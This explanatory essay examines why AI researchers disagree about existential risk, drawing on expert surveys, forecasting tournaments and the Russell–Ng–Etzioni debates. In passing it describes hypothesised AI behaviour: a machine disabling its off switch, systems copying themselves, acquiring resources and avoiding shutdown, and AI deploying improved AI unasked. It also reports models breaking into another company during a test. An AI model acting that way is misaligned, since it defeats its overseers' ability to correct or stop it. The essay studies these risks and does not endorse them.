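# Why AI researchers disagree about risk and policy, and how much of the dispute is about the pace of progress

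## How beliefs about speed lead to beliefs about risk and policy

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the systems they build could one day cause a catastrophe, and about what governments should do in the meantime. The worst outcome they discuss is an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Catastrophic risk* is a broader term for the chance of very large harm, including lesser disasters such as a cyberattack that brings down communications worldwide. People could use AI to cause such disasters, or an AI system could cause them without anyone intending it.

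Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, explained in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016) that a machine pursuing a goal has reason to keep itself running, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. A robot told only to fetch coffee would therefore have an incentive to disable its off switch. A machine can behave this way without malice if it is very capable and its goal differs from what its designers really wanted. Researchers call the work of preventing that mismatch *alignment*.

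Two people can accept Russell's reasoning and still want legislatures to do quite different things if one expects such machines in five years and the other in a century. So part of the disagreement comes from the pace people expect. It is hard to say how much, partly because "how fast?" combines several questions.

### Four questions inside "how fast?"

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach human ability. It concerns *capability progress*, the growth in what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The usual milestone is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and review, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically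 valuable work at or above human level. In its surveys, the research group AI Impacts asks about a more demanding milestone, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In a hard takeoff this happens very quickly, perhaps because AI systems improve their successors. A soft takeoff takes years. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, includes the argument that this would be enough time to prepare.

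**How fast will AI spread into use?** *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into firms and institutions, and it can lag far behind what the technology is able to do. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for HLMI was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. They note that wording alone can move such answers by ten or fifteen years, but most of the 69-year gap would remain.

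**How fast can safety methods and laws follow?** Russell raised this question in undated lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, under the heading "Time is of the essence". He argued that researchers need time to agree on concepts and standards, and that governments need even more time to enact global rules. He also said that few of his colleagues believed superintelligence was imminent, but he wanted them to start this work anyway.

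### From speed to risk to policy

The argument that joins these questions is simple enough. If very capable systems arrive soon, or move through the human range quickly, developers get few chances to watch a system fail, find out why and repair the fault before a stronger one replaces it. Alignment researchers have fewer years to work in. Legislatures usually respond to harm, and there may be little time between the first serious harm and one that nobody can undo. People who expect this tend to favour acting before the harm is visible. People who expect slow change can afford to wait and regulate what actually goes wrong, and they have a good reason to, since rules that legislators write for a technology nobody has yet seen may well miss the mark. (The choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late has a name, the *evidence dilemma*.)

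A hypothetical example shows how much beliefs about speed can change estimates of risk. Two researchers agree that very capable AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrives before safeguards are ready, and a 2% risk if it arrives after. One expects it in 5 years and thinks the safeguards have a 30% chance of being ready by then. The other expects it in 40 years and puts that chance at 95%. Their overall estimates of the risk are therefore about 15% and 3%.

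- Arrival in 5 years: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 2% = 14.0% + 0.6% = 14.6%
- Arrival in 40 years: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.0% + 1.9% = 2.9%

The first researcher is five times as worried as the second, although they agree completely about how dangerous the technology is with and without safeguards.

The arrival date affects the total only through the chance that safeguards are ready, so a long timeline is reassuring only to someone who expects people to use the time to prepare. Each ten-point increase in that chance lowers the total by 1.8 points. Suppose the researcher with the 40-year forecast came to believe that nobody would start serious safety work for another 35 years. Her estimate of the chance that safeguards will be ready might then drop from 95% to 30%, and her total would also be 14.6%.

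McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made this kind of calculation with his own estimates. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures a year's delay is very valuable, but it also prolongs humanity's exposure to other risks. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between *state risks*, which build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition (asteroid strikes, nuclear war), and *step risks*, which spike once, at a transition such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A superintelligence with the right goals could end the state risks, so every year without one adds to them. Natural hazards add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year. Engineered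 pathogens and other future technologies could add far more, and if all the other risks together grew by over one point a year, delay would make humanity less safe.

McAleese calls his figures very uncertain, and his result depends almost entirely on the one-point figure. Using that figure also means assuming that every year of research is equally useful. He gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers can only experiment on the systems they have, and early experiments may be on the wrong kind of machine. If so, a year of research just before arrival is worth more than one long before it, and delaying arrival adds less safety than a constant yearly gain would.

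People can accept the policy half of the argument without being confident that progress will be fast. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not commit to a date and treats a wide range of timelines as plausible. In some of them, what it calls Exceptional AGI, a level at which many of the most severe risks are likely to emerge, arrives before the end of this decade. Developers therefore need safety measures that they can put in place at any time. Sarma and colleagues compare short timelines to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely they are. They also tie different policies to different kinds of speed. Security measures should follow what AI systems can do, whereas help for displaced workers can follow employers' observed behaviour in the labour market.

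### Where the argument can fail

A person may expect fast progress and see little danger in it. If one of the imaginary researchers put the risk without safeguards at 1% instead of 20%, her total risk estimate would not exceed 1%, even if she expected very capable AI next year.

Disputes about AI risk can depend partly on how fast people expect progress to be. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and compare guests who had never debated each other. One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about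 how fast capability will arrive and, separately, about whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. For example, he expects a personal AI assistant to screen out another system's attempts at manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy argues that people would have no chance to try again after an existential failure.

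Recoverability is an example of a *crux*, a question whose answer would change what a person believes about the dispute. If LeCun became convinced that a single failure could be final, gradual development would reassure him much less. Koçak and colleagues found that opponents in the debate on existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts. However, they studied only guests on one podcast, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be what originally convinced them.

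Beliefs about risk may also shape attitudes about speed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The "tool" group preferred AGI to come sooner. This result concerns preferences rather than predictions, but it is consistent with people first deciding that AI is safe and then seeing no reason to slow it down.

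Russell himself holds the opposite combination of views, expecting slower progress but favoring strong regulation. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he doubted that chatbots built on large language models would lead to AGI and thought they might have reached a plateau. He put the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst at 75% and hoped for "a decade of respite" if it did. Yet he wanted governments to regulate AI, and in October 2025 he had signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until developers could do it safely. He favors regulation because he would tolerate very little risk. By analogy with nuclear power, he would accept a chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Both the 14.6% and the invented 2.9% would be intolerable by that standard.

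Sarma and colleagues argue that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still disagree about what to do. A government official and a venture capitalist, for instance, may weigh security against innovation differently, and better forecasts would not resolve that difference.

### The exchanges of 2015 and 2016

The dispute was already public when hardly anyone on either side expected superintelligence soon. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, made its best-known comparison in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Siegel (2015) reposted on the robotics site Robohub that February. Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, once Mars was colonised, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He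 thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had taken in far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did. He worried more about job losses.

Ng kept using the comparison. At a machine-learning conference that December, his example was overpopulation on Alpha Centauri instead of Mars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he returned to the Mars example in March 2016 and again named jobs as the thing to watch.

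Ng was claiming both that the danger is remote and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Russell partly conceded the first claim, writing in a 2016 magazine essay that there were "probably decades in which to plan". He disputed the second. His January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, reversed Ng's Mars comparison. The world, he argued, was behaving as if it were spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. In 2019, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argued at length that when to start worrying depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait until the forty-ninth year to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.

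The asteroid analogy refutes the idea that a risk's distance in time is enough reason to wait. It is a weaker answer to Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, because astronomers can track an asteroid and know the physics, whereas no one in 2015 knew what a superintelligent system would look like. Russell could point to a research programme on machines that start out uncertain about what people value and learn it by observing people's behaviour, but a sceptic could doubt whether such early work would carry over to later systems.

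The second exchange began with a one-question survey in March 2016. On behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a scholarly society called the AAAI asked 193 of its fellows when we will achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* breaks down the 80 replies. None of the respondents expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

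Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it was dangerous. Bostrom had asked about the danger in a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate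 change. They also warned against confident denials, noting that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933 and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within a day. One example doesn't show how often experts make this kind of mistake, but it is a reason not to treat "never" as a safe answer.

Their objection to the survey holds up. The Future of Humanity Institute, which was Bostrom's own institute at Oxford and so not a neutral party, noted that the two surveys had produced similar results. The answer categories were also coarse. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 ticked the same box as someone who expected it in 2500, so the survey could not distinguish Russell's view that it is decades away from Ng's view that it is centuries away.

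In a friendly reply, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent. His dates and Russell's overlap, but they disagreed about whether a problem several decades away needs work now. That depends on how long the work takes. Dafoe and Russell did not estimate this, and Etzioni had asked his respondents only for a date.

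## What surveys of AI researchers show about the size of the disagreement

Etzioni's 2016 survey had 80 replies and a choice of four answers. In the same year, AI Impacts and its collaborators ran a much larger survey, which they repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with mostly the same questions. The results are useful evidence of how far researchers disagree about the speed of progress and about risk. They also show that researchers' answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

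### How the surveys work

The 2023 wave is the best documented. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025. They collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%.

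The organisers gave most questions to random subsets of respondents, so nobody saw every question. They did this to keep the questionnaire short and to test the effect of wording. Two large random groups should hold much the same opinions, so if they give very different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is the likely cause.

Each question about dates came in two versions. In the *fixed probabilities* version, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of reaching a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed years* version, they said how likely the milestone was within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast should give equivalent answers to both. But the fixed probabilities group put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years ahead, and the fixed years group put it 34 years ahead.

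To combine the answers, the organisers fit a smooth curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each person's three replies, showing the probability rising over time, and then average the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can be quite different from the date a typical respondent would give. If 40% of respondents see practically no chance of a milestone this century, the average reaches 50% only when the other 60% are, on average, 83% sure (0.6 × 83% ≈ 50%). That may be decades after the year in which most of them thought the milestone as likely as not.

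### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, to 2060. It then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

The organisers asked a separate group of 774 respondents when *all occupations* would be fully automatable. This group's 50% date was 2116.

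It is hard to see how both dates could be right. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should not take another 69 years before they can do every occupation. The gap does not include time for deployment, because both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and an occupation counted as automatable as soon as somebody could build a machine to do it.

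Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And the question about all occupations came after respondents had given dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs first may well make full automation seem more remote than just reading the words "every task".

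The organisers also used a third, cruder method. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance AI had covered in their research area since they started working in it, and extended that rate in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for all occupations. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because human-level performance in most areas of research is not human-level performance at everything.

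Because the gap is so large, a single quoted date reveals little about what a researcher believes. Two people who cite 2047 and 2116 against each other could expect the same future and be answering different questions. Changes between survey waves are more informative because the wording stayed the same. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the trend depends on the milestone. Of the 18 narrower tasks that respondents had also forecast in 2016, 15 had moved further away.

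### How far apart the respondents are

"Individuals disagreed a lot", AI Impacts wrote of the 2023 forecasts. One of the clearest examples concerns takeoff speed. The organisers described the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked 299 respondents how likely it was to be broadly correct. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the answers were spread across the whole scale:

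| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 23% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 81–100% | 9% |

The most general question about risk was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Almost half of the respondents (47%) gave at least 10%.

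Much of this uncertainty is within individual researchers' own forecasts rather than between camps. Asked separately about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

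Wording affects the risk answers too. Another random group estimated the probability that human *inability to control* AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This is one of the ways AI advances could cause those outcomes, so it should not be more likely than all the ways together. Yet this group's median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. Grace and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from the report on a 2022 forecasting tournament. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the organisers asked, and those who had first seen the odds of some rare events gave much lower figures. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, but nobody has shown that they are immune to this effect.

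Headlines about the 2023 wave said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected. The 5% figure is a poor summary of such scattered answers, and it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Similar estimates from language models don't make it more reliable. Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and warned that their answers probably echo their training data, which includes published expert polls.

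### What the respondents wanted

The organisers also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the 675 who answered, 38.4% chose faster progress, 26.9% the current speed and 34.7% slower progress. About 25 more people chose "faster" than "slower", a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was clearer at the extremes, where 15.6% chose "much faster" and 4.8% chose "much slower".

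Respondents were told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes one of the main objections to slowing down, that competitors might not. Their answers therefore don't show whether they would support a particular policy. A researcher could answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose a law that slowed only the companies in one country.

The surveyed researchers agreed much more about safety than about the right pace of progress. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

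The organisers also showed respondents Russell's summary of the alignment problem and asked questions relevant to his dispute with Ng and Etzioni. Most respondents agreed with Russell that the problem matters, with 54% calling it very important or among the most important problems in the field. A majority (57%) also thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they were evenly divided over whether it deserves priority now, with 31% saying it was more valuable to work on *today* than other problems and 30% saying it was less valuable.

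### The wave of December 2024

The organisers ran a fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the main results. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. The 50% date for HLMI was now 2042. The gap between the two questions about full automation had narrowed but was still more than half a century:

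| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this probably reflects a small change in opinion. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from roughly 47% to 51%. Once that share passes half, the median has to be at least 10%. The mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

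Respondents were now evenly split on pace, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. Portfolio also reports which dangers respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first at 83%, compared with 46% for a powerful AI having the wrong goals and 43% for one causing a catastrophe. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance when asked for a number and still think first of something else.

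These answers describe opinion at the end of 2024, so they predate everything that happened in AI in 2025 and 2026.

### Do short timelines go with high estimates of risk?

If expectations about the pace of progress drive beliefs about risk, respondents who expect HLMI soon should give higher probabilities of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues do not report whether this is the case, but they have published the anonymised answers, so others could check.

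Comparing the waves gives no clear answer. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date came 13 years closer, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome *fell*, from 14% to 9%. Between 2023 and 2024 the date came another five years closer and estimates of extinction risk rose a little. The second change fits the argument from speed, and the first goes against it. (The 2023 wave drew on more venues than the 2022 wave, but respondents from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as the rest.)

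Comparing regions is not much more helpful. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America. Earlier timelines went with higher risk estimates on that question, but on the separate question about HLMI's long-run effects, the Asian group gave the same 5% to an extremely bad outcome as everyone else and a higher probability to an extremely good one. People from different regions also differ in many ways besides their timelines. The surveys therefore show that researchers disagree widely about both speed and risk, but not how closely the two disagreements are connected.

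### Who did not answer

About 85% of the people whom the 2023 invitation reached did not take part, so the results are off if their views differ from those of the people who did. Among respondents, 47% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. For the true share among everyone invited to be 25%, only about 21% of nonrespondents could hold that view, less than half the rate among respondents. A difference that large is possible, but it would need some explanation.

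The most obvious possible source of bias is that worried people are more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The organisers tried to limit this effect by describing the topic vaguely in the invitation and by paying people who had no particular interest in it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The organisers complain in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its robustness.

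The organisers also looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Neither group's answers on risk differed much from everyone else's, which is some evidence that their lower response rates did not skew the results much. But the comparison covers only visible traits, and non-respondents may still hold different opinions from the people who replied.

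A more serious gap is in who gets invited. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 wave think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. These researchers see the most capable systems first, but they also have a financial and career stake in the technology, so including them would add both information and bias.

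### Other panels and other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts specific forecasting questions to AI experts and to *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, and tracks the accuracy of their answers. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI could assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%.

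A forecast date can mislead if it is conditional on AGI arriving. Suppose an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Overall, she gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so the date by which she gives it an even chance is after 2050.

Survey answers also depend on definitions. A poll by the news site Cybernews set a much lower bar than HLMI, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 22.3% of the researchers thought such a system already existed in October 2026. Another 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.

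The poll is weak evidence about researchers in general. Only 103 people took part, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. The poll was also open to contributors to papers that had not been peer reviewed. Its timing may have affected the answers, since it ran online from 1 to 9 October, after weeks of alarming news. In late July, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

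Just over half of the respondents (52.4%) thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought that it already existed or would arrive within five years. If all 103 answered both questions, at least 19 of them held both views. Most of these people presumably expect the breakthrough soon, even though doubts about current methods are often taken as a sign of long timelines.

Playtech reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to cover the same poll, but reports that more than half favoured slowing *or stopping* development. In December 2024, 34% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but they reached different people and asked different questions, so comparing them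 cannot show that it did.

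## An experiment in getting opposed forecasters to agree

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, unlike survey respondents, had to defend their answers to people who disagreed with them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, held the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, who were superforecasters or experts in a relevant field such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

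*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear and biological risks, but the gap was widest for AI. Four months of discussion did little to change either group's views or narrow that gap.

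Expectations about near-term progress don't seem to account for a gap of that size. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both groups thought the inputs to AI progress would grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with those of the research group Epoch. The superforecasters expected spending on training to rise by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. (The experts in this comparison came from all the tournament's fields, so many of them did not work on AI.)

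In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that the two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. He also suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months, with a dozen other questions to discuss, was too little time to absorb them.

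### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with a much smaller and more intensive project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in detail, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in December 2025. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

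The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. For the "concerned" group, the organisers wanted 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

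Every participant forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An event counted only if it caused human extinction or kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

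| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The debate caused little of even this small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

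This result is not unusual for the format. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together and look at the data, whereas the forecasters were arguing about events up to 77 years away.

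Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the dispute. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or seen the world differently in ways that had little to do with AI.

Misunderstanding is the easiest of these explanations to doubt. At the end, the organisers asked all participants for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. The concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that extinction would take many separate failures and that killing everybody is hard, while the sceptics knew the concerned group thought that alignment was technically difficult and that competition would make developers careless. Some people complained that the other side had misread them, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But 80 hours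 is far more time than most people spend on their opponents' case, so Alexander's explanation looks much weaker than it did after the tournament.

### How to measure a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. The organisers ranked them using two measures of how much each answer would matter.

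*Value of information* measures how much one person would learn from the answer. In the organisers' example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. She will lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average to her present estimate (0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%), because if she expected to be more worried later, she ought to be more worried now.

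Her average estimate therefore cannot change, but her uncertainty can. The usual measure of the uncertainty in a forecast *p* is its entropy, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when she is certain and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the example works out as follows:

- Uncertainty now, at 25%: 0.244
- If the event happens, at 6.2%: 0.101
- If it does not, at 29.7%: 0.264
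- Expected uncertainty afterwards: 0.20 × 0.101 + 0.80 × 0.264 = 0.231

The answer would remove, on average, about 0.013 of her total uncertainty of 0.244 about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, or about 5%. The median concerned participant's best question would also remove about 5%. The median sceptic's best question would remove 9.5%, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% has only about a seventieth as much uncertainty to remove as she does.

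A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. *Value of discrimination* measures how much less they would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, whose result was the median among the 121 possible pairs:

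| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The organisers combined the two forecasts of the event into a single 22% chance. Weighted by that chance, the two possible gaps average 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the expected reduction is 5.35% of the gap, which they convert to 1.2 points.

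The gap narrows only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the event is. If both had given it the same chance, each one's expected estimate would equal the present one, and the expected gap would stay at 22.7 percentage points. A good shared crux therefore needs two people who disagree about whether something will happen but largely agree about what it would mean. If the dispute about AI risk were mostly about speed, such questions should be easy to find, because one side would expect a milestone soon, the other would expect it much later, and both would agree that reaching it was dangerous.

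### What the next few years could settle

The organisers put 33 of the candidate questions to both groups as quick forecasts and a few to them again for longer study. The two groups did expect different things by 2030, but they also disagreed about what those things would mean. These are the median answers for five of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
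|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it, without anyone asking | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| The computing needed for a record score on a major benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| A robot builds a complex model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
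| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

The concerned group thought all five were more likely, so they did expect faster change. The sceptics, however, thought AI was more likely to solve new mathematical problems (20% against 10%). If an AI system had written and released a better AI-writing program on its own initiative by 2030, both groups would know that progress had been very fast, but their estimates of the risk would still be more than a hundred times apart, at 30% for the concerned group and 0.21% for the sceptics.

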